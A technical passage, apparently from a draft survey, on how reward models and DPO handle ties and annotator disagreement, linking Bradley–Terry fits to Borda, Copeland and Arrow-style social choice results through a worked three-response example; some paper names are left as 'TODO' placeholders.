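Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, used the Rao–Kupper model to calculate the error caused by forbidding ties. They assumed that annotators who see a tie toss a fair coin, and proved that a Bradley–Terry fit then gives a gap closer to zero than the true one. For P against N, the gap shrinks from 0.221 to 0.201. The error cannot exceed $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, where $\theta = e^{\eta}$, but this limit is almost 1 when $\theta = 5$. These results assume that the Rao–Kupper model is true. If Davidson's model were true instead, the gap would have shrunk from 0.288. Both models fit the counts of 40, 30 and 30 exactly, so this pair gives no evidence about which describes the annotators better.

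### One tie parameter for the whole dataset

Developers usually use one tie parameter for every pair in the dataset, and then tie labels affect the gap in Davidson's model too. A tie label has the same effect on the gap as half a win for each response when $\nu$ is fixed, or one whole win for each in the Rao–Kupper model when $\eta$ is fixed. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that, as a result, if every option is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Borda scores also produce this ranking, because they count a tie as half a win.

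Some researchers choose the parameter by hand. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives $\eta = \log 3$, or about 1.10. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) sets $\eta$ to 0.5, so equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. Liu and colleagues use $\theta = 5$ in their larger experiments, so equally good responses tie 67% of the time. Fitting P against N gives a gap of 0.307 with Chen and colleagues' threshold, 0.204 with *TODO*'s and 0.454 with Liu and colleagues'. The largest gap is more than twice the smallest, although the labels and the formula are the same.

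With a single parameter, the model also can't distinguish a split among annotators from indifference. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) observes that in both models, a tie becomes more likely as the scores move closer together. If the parameter is the same for every pair, the predicted chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the scores, so a pair that splits annotators and a pair they are indifferent about get the same prediction when their gaps are equal.

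Consider a dataset with only two pairs of responses and 100 labels for each. On one pair, 50 annotators prefer each response and nobody answers "about the same". On the other, all 100 annotators answer "about the same". By symmetry, the best gap for the split is zero. The best gap for the other pair is also zero, because that is where a tie is most likely. Half of the 200 labels are ties, so the fitted parameter makes equal responses tie half the time:

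| Pair | Actual labels (first, second, tie) | Fitted gap | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50, 50, 0 | 0 | 25, 25, 50 |
| General indifference | 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 25, 25, 50 |

The prediction is wrong for both pairs. The labels show clearly which pair divides people, but a model with one score per response and one tie parameter cannot represent that information.

A separate tie parameter for each pair would distinguish an even split from shared indifference. In Davidson's model, $\nu$ would be zero for the split and grow without limit for the pair that nobody cares about. But the score gap for the split would still be zero, and reinforcement learning uses only the scores. To make the assistant handle the two cases differently, a developer would have to use the tie parameter elsewhere, for instance to decide which prompts need different answers for different users. The parameter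 also wouldn't show whether the votes that weren't ties came from groups with firm preferences or from people who waver.

Estimating a parameter for each pair takes many labels per pair, and most preference datasets have few. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) had the same problem in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, where they divide the reward gap by a noise scale that varies from prompt to prompt. Votes for one response or the other determine only the ratio of the gap to the scale, since doubling both changes no probability. They prove that a single comparison cannot separate the two even if the developer knows how large a margin each grade of preference strength represents. Most of their prompts had only one distinct pair of responses, so they trained one network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. A developer could predict tie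 parameters in a similar way, but the accuracy of the predictions would depend on how well a prompt's features indicate whether people are indifferent to the answer.

### Training with tie labels

Most experiments on ties use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the language model's own probabilities supply the reward gap:

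$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\right]$$

Training then minimises the usual logistic loss on this gap. To allow ties, researchers replace the Bradley–Terry probabilities in the loss with those of Rao and Kupper or Davidson. If a tied pair's gap is already zero, plain DPO must still treat one of the responses as the winner, so it raises that response's probability and lowers the other's. The loss for a tie changes neither probability, and if the gap moves away from zero, it pushes the gap back.

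Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. When the team added the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, performance got worse. With either of the models that allow ties, performance was about as good as with plain DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the reference policy. The summarization results were similar. The team had no quality scores for the summaries, so they used as ties the pairs that an earlier DPO model scored closest together.

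The team also measured the gaps on held-out translation pairs. With the weakest of three penalties, plain DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average gap of 0.7, but with a standard deviation of 13.2. It often strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, sometimes the slightly better one and sometimes the slightly worse. Training on ties reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper loss and 2.0 with Davidson's. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, also reports that a plain Bradley–Terry fit often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps. It uses a loss that includes ties to bring those gaps close to zero.

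Chen and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify the translation pairs as clear or tied. A model trained with plain DPO on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones. Training with ties and the Rao–Kupper loss raised accuracy on tied pairs to 72% but lowered it on clear pairs to 75%.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. A pair counted as tied if GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score. Their Rao–Kupper method, TODO, averaged higher than plain DPO across six standard benchmarks in every setting. Mistral-7B's biggest advantage, 71.0 against 66.2, came with no ties in the training data. At 10% and 20% ties, its advantage was less than half a point. The threshold alone therefore seems to explain much of the improvement, because it trains the model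 toward a larger score gap on pairs with a clear winner.

The strongest evidence that the tie labels themselves help comes from a smaller comparison using human votes. Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. When ties made up 17% of the training data, TODO's accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while plain DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. On the GPT-4 data, a 20% share of ties lowered the accuracy of both methods.

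Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels, so they asked two language models whether the responses in each pair of a large Anthropic dataset were equally good. Llama 3-70B found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen2-72B found 3,553. This fourfold difference suggests that the number of ties in a dataset depends heavily on the labeller. Training with the Rao–Kupper loss did better against plain DPO as the proportion of ties rose, as judged by the model that had not labelled the ties.

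*TODO* and Chen and colleagues' experiments date from 2024, and later work has tested the idea under harder conditions. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct, reversed or really a tie. One test deliberately added tied pairs to the training data and compared PLC-DPO with DPO trained on the same data, using a scale where 50 means equal performance. PLC-DPO scored 58.3 with no added ties and 68.5 when 30% of the pairs were ties, with a small dip at 10%. Another method, RE-PO, stayed between 44.9 and 51.6. On MultiPref, a dataset that records how far human annotators agree, PLC-DPO's estimated tie probability differed significantly between pairs with unanimous and divided annotators. The estimate seems to respond to disagreement as well as to equal quality, which is a problem for a developer who wants to distinguish the two.

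Other recent results favour leaving ties out. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of chatbot comparisons in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems predicted outcomes 1–3% more accurately when they ignored the draws. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, so the researchers suggest that a draw is better evidence about the question than about whether the two chatbots are equally good. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the ties but keeps the tied responses. Its method arranges several responses to a prompt in layers, from best to worst, and compares responses only across layers. Tied responses share a layer, so a pair of them adds nothing to the loss. Responses that cannot be ranked also share a layer, so the method treats incomparability like a tie.

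Nearly all the ties in the training experiments were between responses of similar quality, as measured by a metric, a language model or a vote. The experiments give good reason not to force a winner on such pairs, but they provide little evidence about a pair like P and N, where some people are indifferent and others want opposite things.

### Asking which responses are acceptable

A developer can also show annotators one response at a time and ask whether it is acceptable, instead of asking for comparisons. An annotator may then accept several responses, or none. Each annotator's labels divide the responses into two classes. The economist Ken-ichi Inada showed in 1964 that majority voting cannot produce a cycle like Condorcet's if everyone divides the options this way and is indifferent within each class.

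An annotator prefers A to B only if she accepts A and rejects B. Annotators who accept both or reject both don't affect A's lead over B, so that lead equals the number who accept A minus the number who accept B. Majority voting therefore ranks responses by how many annotators accept them. A ranking by counts cannot contain a cycle, so one score per response is enough to represent it exactly.

Inada's condition is strict, however. The three people in Condorcet's example each rank A, B and C without ties, and asking them which responses are acceptable does not change those preferences. If each accepts only her favourite, every response gets one vote and the labels show a three-way tie instead of a cycle, although the three people still disagree.

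The same loss can change the result for P and N. Suppose Groups 1 and 3 accept both P and N, while Group 2 accepts only N. Then 100 annotators accept N and 70 accept P, so N wins, even though P beats N by 40 to 30 in a direct comparison. If Group 1 instead accepts only P, the counts are 70 for P and 60 for N, so P wins. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases. The result depends on how strict Group 1 is about what it accepts, which a developer can shift by changing the instructions.

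But acceptability labels can show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Comparisons cannot, because they determine only the differences between scores. If a developer fits scores so that $\sigma(r(x,y))$ is the share of annotators who accept $y$, a score of zero means that half of them accept it. Two responses that everyone accepts then score much higher than two that everyone rejects, even though the gap within each pair is the same.

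In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected acceptability labels in Malaysia on prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, and three of the 20 participants judged all three. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two participants. A system that kept only the most widely accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones. For a prompt about using the Malay language in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

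The participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements. When the researchers kept one winner per prompt, the response in position A won 57 times, B 36 and C 14. When they counted every response with majority support, the totals were nearly level at 79, 80 and 73. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the 107 prompts had no single most accepted response.

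Participants judged 963 responses and marked 625 of them (65%) as acceptable. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore shows that people accept many responses, but it is not evidence that particular groups share a view of which ones. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples. They describe the study as diagnostic and do not claim that it represents Malaysia as a whole.

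Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model or ask the same participants for forced choices, so the study does not measure how much a real reward model would lose. A reward model scores every response, so if it gave two widely accepted responses similar scores, the trained assistant could still produce both. The study's argument applies most directly to methods that keep only the best response. It also applies when an annotator must choose between two responses she finds acceptable, because her label records one as the loser and does not show that she accepted both.

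## What standard training does with disagreement

Every gap calculated so far came from fitting P against N alone, and nearly every treatment of the ties put P ahead. When the data also include the same annotators' labels for Q, the same training procedure puts N ahead of P, although no annotator has changed her mind. This follows from a theorem that connects the Bradley–Terry fit to Borda's voting rule.

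### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Write $p(y,z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, with each tie adding one half to both sides, so that $p(y,z) + p(z,y) = 1$. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the logistic loss is proportional to

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y,z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

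At the lowest point of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of $y$, this condition is

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - p(y,z)\Big] = 0$$

Inside the brackets, $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$ is the share that the model predicts for $y$ against $z$, and $p(y,z)$ is the actual share in the labels. The fit therefore makes each response's predicted shares add up to the same total as its actual shares. The model can still be wrong about every pair, as long as the errors for each response cancel.

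Call the total of the actual shares $B(y)$. It equals the Borda score multiplied by the number of rival responses, so it ranks the responses in the same order. Now add one half to both sides of the condition, which amounts to comparing $y$ with itself and calling the result a tie:

$$f\big(r(y)\big) = B(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big)$$

The sum in $f$ runs over all the responses, so $f$ is the same function for every response. Each term increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. One response therefore has a larger $r$ than another exactly when it has a larger $B$, so the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

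According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo found the condition on the totals in 1929, in a paper on tournament results, and several others rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues (2009) stated the link to Borda's rule without that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link for reward models when the labels depend on the annotators' identities but the model never sees those identities. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO produces the same ranking when responses are ordered by how much training raises their probability relative to the reference policy.

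The proof assumes that the developer has enough labels to know every pairwise share and that the model can give each response any score. A real network scores all responses with one set of weights, which can prevent it from ranking one response above another even when every annotator prefers it. The proof also assumes that all pairs appear equally often or that both responses in each pair are drawn at random from one distribution. In the second case, the Borda score becomes an average weighted by that distribution. Finally, the loss must have a minimum. If one response won every comparison, raising its score would always reduce the loss further. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the squared scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, which adds an increasing term to $f$ and leaves the ranking unchanged.

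### Fitting the three responses together

If each tie counts as half a win, P gets 0.55 against N and 0.70 against Q, for a total of 1.25. N gets 0.45 against P and 1.00 against Q, for a total of 1.45. Q's total is 0.30. Each response has two rivals, so its Borda score is half its total. N has the highest Borda score, so it ranks first under the theorem. With Q's score fixed at zero, the fitted scores are about 1.58 for P and 1.90 for N.

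| Pair | Share in the labels | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| P over N | 55% | 42% |
| P over Q | 70% | 83% |
| N over Q | 100% | 87% |

The model is wrong about each pair by 13 percentage points. The errors cancel for each response, as the proof implies. P's predicted share is too low against N and too high against Q, so its total is still 1.25. But the model predicts that most annotators would choose N over P, when more of them prefer P.

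More labels would not close the 13-point gap, which arises because no three scores can match the annotators' preferences under the logistic formula. When reinforcement learning uses these scores with $\beta = 10$ and a reference policy that gives P and N equally often, the optimal policy gives N about 25 times as often as P. When the scores were fitted to P and N alone, with ties counted in the same way, the policy gave P about 7 times as often as N.

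Dropping the tie labels moves the result further from the head-to-head vote. N's lead over P grows from about 0.32 to 0.42, and the optimal policy now gives N about 70 times as often as P. Dropping ties helped P when we fitted the pair alone, but it helps N here because a tie counted as half a win for each response pulls the two scores together, whichever is ahead. In the joint fit, the comparisons with Q put N ahead, so removing the ties lets N's lead grow. The developer has dropped 30 of the 100 labels on the only comparison that N loses, so the comparisons with Q now carry more weight.

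### Taking a majority vote before training

A developer with several labels for each pair of responses can replace those labels before training with a single majority label, which indicates the response that more annotators preferred. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems have used majority labels and treated the minority's answers as noise.

After the vote, each pairwise share is either 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of contests it wins. The Borda theorem still applies, but the ranking is now by majority wins, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, P comes first with two wins, N has one and Q has none.

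A response that beats every other response in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and P is one here. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it ranks such a response first whenever there is one. Ordinary training is not Condorcet consistent, since it ranks N first here. But it never ranks a Condorcet winner last, because a response that gets more than half of the votes against every rival has a Borda score above the average of one half.

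Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that training on majority labels is Condorcet consistent and respects unanimity. They assume that every annotator ranks all the responses without ties, that the data cover every pair, and that the model can give each response any score. The guarantee can fail if these conditions aren't met. For example, they say that ties can be resolved arbitrarily, but if the developer resolved all 30 ties between P and N in favour of N, N would be the Condorcet winner instead.

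Xiao and colleagues also suggest why ordinary RLHF works well in practice. Most developers pay for only one label per pair, so the share of annotators preferring each response is already 1 or 0, and the fit matches Copeland's method. They prove that if each pair has exactly one label and some response wins all its recorded comparisons, that response gets the highest score. They call this benefit largely incidental, a result of the cost of labelling.

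The winner in this result is the winner among the labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose a developer draws one annotator at random for each of the three pairs, and indifferent annotators toss a fair coin. N then wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and P wins both of its own 38.5% of the time. In the remaining 16.5% the labels form a cycle, and all three responses get the same score. N therefore wins more often than P, although P wins the vote in the population. If one annotator instead ranks all the responses, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the winner is just her favourite. A network that learns from thousands of similar prompts averages over many such draws, which should bring it back towards the population's shares and the Borda ranking. The theorem is correct, but it gives little reason to think that single labels protect majorities.

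### Forty against thirty, with thirty indifferent

P's victory over N also depends on what counts as a majority. More annotators prefer P than N, which gives P a relative majority, but only 40 of the 100 prefer P, which is short of an absolute majority.

Researchers use both definitions. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defines a Condorcet winner by relative majorities, so P qualifies. Xiao and colleagues require a share above one half, which P also reaches if the developer drops the ties (57%) or counts each as half a win (55%). If she keeps the ties in the total but credits them to neither response, P has 40% and N has 30%, so the pair produces no majority label. P and N then have one win each, both over Q, and training gives them equal scores.

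The mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem in 1952 that supports the relative majority. He considered a vote between two options in which each person may support one, support the other or be indifferent, and the result may be a tie. He showed that simple majority rule, which compares the numbers of supporters and ignores the indifferent, is the only rule with four properties:

- It gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
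- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- If an option is tied or ahead, and one voter moves in its favour while nobody else moves, that option wins.

A rule that requires an absolute majority to win, and otherwise gives a tie, fails the last of May's conditions, under which a single changed vote must break a tie. With 40 annotators for P, 30 for N and 30 indifferent, the rule gives a tie. If one indifferent annotator comes to prefer P, the count becomes 41 to 30, but the result is still a tie.

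Someone might still want an absolute majority before an assistant takes one side of a political question, because taking sides has a drawback that silence does not. That person would be rejecting May's requirement to treat both options alike, or asking for more than a bare lead before the assistant treats the matter as settled. The theorem shows what the choice involves but does not imply that every question deserves the same threshold.

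For a single pair, a Bradley–Terry fit with ties dropped or halved gives the higher score to the option with more supporters, so it agrees with May's majority rule. Borda and majority voting can conflict once there are three responses. May's theorem covers only two options, and applying majority rule to each pair can produce a cycle. In Condorcet's example with three voters, each option wins once, so both Copeland's rule and the Bradley–Terry fit leave a three-way tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that random variation in training would probably give one response a slightly higher score, and the language model would then learn to favour it for no good reason. They propose a rule that spreads probability over the responses instead.

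How often cycles matter in practice is unclear. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among poor responses does not prevent a good response from beating them all.

### Broad acceptance against head-to-head wins

The two rules rank P and N differently because they count the votes against Q differently. Under majority voting, N's unanimous victory over Q counts as one win, just like P's 70 to 30 victory. In the Borda ranking, N gains 0.30 over P from these comparisons and loses only 0.10 in its direct comparison with P.

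N has a good claim to come first because nobody ranks it last, whereas Group 2 ranks P last. A response usually gets a high Borda score when most people prefer it to most alternatives, and Halpern and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how broadly people accept a response. Group 2 also places Q between N and P, which suggests, but does not prove, that its members see a wide gap between the two. Group 1 places nothing between P and N. A majority vote between P and N cannot take Q's position into account.

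Majority labels also discard the size of the minority. The three labels in the example are consistent with a single ranking, so without a penalty on the scores, the gaps would grow without limit. The gap between P and N is 1.76 with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.39 with $\lambda = 0.01$. In each case, the gap between N and Q is the same as the gap between P and N, although annotators preferred N to Q unanimously and P to N by only 40 to 30. The developer's choice of penalty determines how strongly the assistant favours P, and the number of people who disagree has no effect unless they become the majority. In ordinary training, by contrast, a growing minority reduces the winner's lead.

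Critics of Borda's rule say that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues' synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility from an option was $a$. From 0.8 upwards, half of the population got $2a$ and the other half got nothing. The option at 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than the option at 0.7. But half of the population ranks it near the bottom, so its Borda score is about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for the option at 0.7. An ordinary preference model trained on comparisons between these options gave scores that closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the average utilities.

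In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary gets the highest Borda score, although no group strongly favours it and the long and short summaries both have a higher average reward. Majority voting would also choose the medium summary, since it beats each of the others with about 50.3% of the votes. The example is therefore an objection to ignoring the intensity of preferences, which both rules do. The objection to Borda's rule in particular is that it can rank another response above one that wins every direct contest, as it does with P.

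Annotators may also be able to gain by answering dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda's rule gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the members of Group 1 want P to win and prefer N to Q. If they all answer "Q" whenever they compare N with Q, N's total falls from 1.45 to 1.05 and P comes first, even though they answer honestly about P. In practice, they would have to coordinate and guess which other responses were in the data, so the risk is greatest when a group knows that the labels will train a widely used assistant.

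### How the other sampled responses change the result

Q cannot win under either rule, but including it changes whether P or N wins under Borda's rule. If the developer had never sampled Q, P would have beaten N by 0.55 to 0.45. Borda's rule therefore violates what social choice theorists call "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the requirement that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

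Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the problem with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red has the highest Borda score, although blue would have come first without green.

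In the car example, we can work out exactly how much Q matters. Suppose the developer draws the responses for each comparison from a distribution in which Q has probability $q$. N's Borda score minus P's is then

$$0.30\,q - 0.05\,(1-q)$$

which is positive when $q$ is above one seventh. If more than one in seven sampled responses argues against the ban, the reward model prefers the balanced answer. If fewer do, it prefers the answer in favour of the ban. The samples usually come from a language model, so the result depends on how often that model happens to argue against the ban.

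Shirali and colleagues constructed an even more sensitive case, in which two equally large groups strongly disagree about two responses and a third response lies between them. Raising the third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data, because those two are almost tied when compared directly. The researchers also tested the effect with a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate the preferences of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. When all four answer options were sampled equally often, the option with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group. When the researchers shifted a fifth of the sampling probability, a different option came first.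 Participants each chose one answer and did not compare pairs, so this result also depends on a model of their preferences.

Near-duplicate responses often unbalance the sample, because a language model tends to express the same few answers in many wordings. Suppose it produces three versions of P, four of N and one of Q, and annotators treat each version like the original. The duplicates reduce Q's share to one response in eight, which is below one seventh, so N loses its lead and every version of P scores higher than every version of N.

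Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one hardly changes any of the scores. They prove that the standard fit is not robust, even when the developer knows every pairwise share. Their remedy multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of its two responses. To find the weights, the developer represents every possible response as a point in space. A response's weight is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data.

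For example, three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate of the last response at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original keeps only 0.025. Together they have 0.42, a little more than the 0.375 that the original had alone, and the weights of the other two fall slightly. Both changes shrink as the duplicate gets closer to the original. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust, provided that each annotator's reward changes only gradually across the space.

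They also tried both methods on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini generated the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers trained a standard reward model on the original dataset, descriptions focused on romance scored highest, but after they added near-duplicates, those focused on art did. The weighted model's average scores for the three topics stayed about the same. Procaccia and colleagues do not claim this shows how common the problem is, and they expect ordinary descriptions of Paris to mix the topics more evenly. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for each pair of responses, but a response in a real dataset often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses to get around this.

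The weighting makes the scores stable, but a developer still has to decide what to measure. In the car example, the weighted fit puts N ahead of P if Q's region covers more than one seventh of the space, however many copies of each answer the language model writes. The size of that region depends on how the developer turns text into points, how she measures distance and which responses she counts as possible. The annotators were not asked how large it should be. Halpern and colleagues say more generally that the method is robust relative to a chosen geometry.

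Majority labels avoid part of this problem. P beats both N and Q, so it stays first however many copies of them the developer adds. This protection disappears when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives each response one win. If the language model writes C twice and the developer includes both copies, B beats two responses while A still beats only one, so Copeland's rule puts B first.

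## Scoring disputed pairs as equal, and the limits of one scale

Ordinary training ranks N first and majority labels rank P first, so the reward model overrules some annotators either way. A developer who would rather not take sides might propose a simpler rule that gives two responses the same score if annotators are split on them, and scores one higher only if nobody objects.

The economist Amartya Sen studied this idea around 1970 as the Pareto-extension rule. The rule ranks one option above another if at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody strictly prefers the other. It treats every other pair as equally good. In the car example, P ties with both N and Q, but N ranks above Q.

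The rule treats all annotators alike and never overrules anyone's strict preference. It ranks each pair using only people's views of that pair, so the ranking doesn't depend on how often a language model generates arguments against the ban. That frequency decided the winner under Borda's rule. The developer also doesn't need to know how large each group is or how much its members care.

The drawback is that any group, however small, can veto a preference. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer P to Q, the rule scores the two as equal, and it would do the same if the split were 99 to 1. Labeling mistakes can have the same effect. If 100 annotators agree completely but each independently mislabels 1% of pairs, all 100 labels will match on only about 37% of pairs. A veto also preserves the reference policy's existing tendencies, since the optimal policy leaves the odds between equally scored responses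 unchanged.

### Arrow's conditions and the oligarchy theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings into one collective ranking, where both may include ties. Applied to annotators, its conditions are these:

- The rule gives a result for every possible profile of weak orders.
- The result is itself a weak order, so its ties carry over: if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C.
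- The rule respects unanimity.
- The rule respects independence of irrelevant alternatives, so other responses don't affect how it ranks a pair.
- No annotator is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three responses and a finite number of annotators. Each condition looks mild on its own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result startling.

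A reward model always produces a weak order, so its training must break one of the other conditions. Ordinary training breaks independence, which is why adding Q could change the order of P and N. The Pareto-extension rule keeps independence but does not always produce a weak order, because A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. Its strict rankings are still transitive, because if nobody objects to ranking A above B or B above C, nobody objects to ranking A above C.

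The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that relaxing the weak order in this way still leaves at least one person with a veto, in a paper he wrote in 1969–70 but did not publish until 2014. If a rule accepts every profile, respects unanimity and independence, and produces strict rankings that are transitive, though its ties need not be, then some set of people must form an oligarchy, which is a dictatorship if it has only one member. If all members of the oligarchy strictly prefer A to B, the result ranks A higher, and if even one of them does, the result cannot rank B higher. A developer who treats all annotators alike must put all of them in the oligarchy, which gives each of them a veto.

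Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, instead allowed the rule to leave some pairs unranked but required its rankings, including ties, to be transitive. He found a similar group. When all its members strictly prefer A to B, the rule ranks A above B, and when two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair, the rule leaves that pair unranked.

Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that some veto power remains even under a much weaker requirement, that strict rankings never form a cycle. If there are more options than people, someone must be able to veto a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that one person can veto approaches 100%. A language model can write an unlimited number of responses, so this limit is more relevant to RLHF than to most elections.

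All these theorems assume that people might hold any combination of rankings. Majority voting avoids the problem if annotators only sort responses into acceptable and unacceptable, as in Inada's result. Dai and Fleisig also warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input is unworkable, because the properties worth having depend on the decision. A developer may want to give each group a veto on a contested political question, but a veto on whether a summary should include the main point would let one careless annotator block an obvious improvement.

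### Why no three scores fit the example

For the car example, the Pareto-extension rule requires

$$r(P) = r(N), \qquad r(P) = r(Q), \qquad r(N) > r(Q)$$

The two equations imply $r(N) = r(Q)$, which contradicts the inequality. If the developer keeps both ties, the reward model scores N and Q as equally good, although all 100 annotators prefer N. If she keeps the unanimous preference for N over Q, she must give P a different score from N, from Q or from both, which sides with one group on at least one disputed pair. More labels or a larger network would not help, because no three scores satisfy both equations and the inequality. The contradiction doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups either, and arises even if only one annotator has Group 2's ranking and all the others have Group 1's.

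Suppose she tries anyway, and trains on labels in which both splits are 50–50 and N always beats Q. The fitted reward is highest for N, 0.76 lower for P, and another 0.76 lower for Q. With $\beta = 10$ and a reference policy that gives P and N equally often, the optimal policy gives N about 1,900 times as often as P. After ordinary training on the original labels, with ties counted as half a win, the ratio was about 25, so labelling P and N as equal has made the assistant favour N much more strongly.

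### Reading small gaps as ties

The scores may not need to be exactly equal. The developer could treat any gap up to some threshold $t$ as a tie, just as the judges in Rao and Kupper's model miss small differences. Dai and Fleisig use a similar margin to define unanimity for reward models. If every annotator's utility for one response exceeds her utility for another by more than $\varepsilon$, the reward gap should exceed $\varepsilon$ too. They reason that very small preferences may matter less than larger ones.

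A threshold works for the three responses. Suppose $t = 1$ and N scores 1.6, P scores 0.8 and Q scores 0. P ties with both N and Q because its score is within 1 of theirs, while N beats Q because their scores differ by 1.6, which is more than $t$.

Now add a response M, which sets out both sides but ends by leaning against the ban, and suppose everyone ranks it between N and Q. Annotators are split on P and M as well, since Group 2 prefers M and the other two groups prefer P. The unanimous preferences for N over M and for M over Q require

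$$r(N) - r(M) > t, \quad r(M) - r(Q) > t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(N) - r(Q) > 2t$$

But P must tie with both N and Q, which requires

$$r(N) - r(P) \le t, \quad r(P) - r(Q) \le t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(N) - r(Q) \le 2t$$

No threshold satisfies both. With $t = 1$, N has to score more than 2 above Q, so no score for P is within 1 of both N and Q.

Ordinary differences in quality cause the same problem. If P′ and Q′ are copies of P and Q full of spelling mistakes, everyone prefers P to P′ and Q to Q′. But supporters of the ban still prefer P′ to Q, and opponents still prefer Q′ to P. The two unanimous preferences require $r(P) - r(P') + r(Q) - r(Q') > 2t$, but the splits between P and Q′ and between Q and P′ require the same sum to be at most $2t$. Giving each response its own threshold would solve the problem with M but not this one.

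Even where a threshold fits the preferences, reinforcement learning does not use it. At $\beta = 10$, the gap of 0.8 between N and P multiplies the odds by about 3,000, although the developer treats it as a tie. She would also have to change the training objective so that gaps below the threshold had no effect.

### Several scores instead of one

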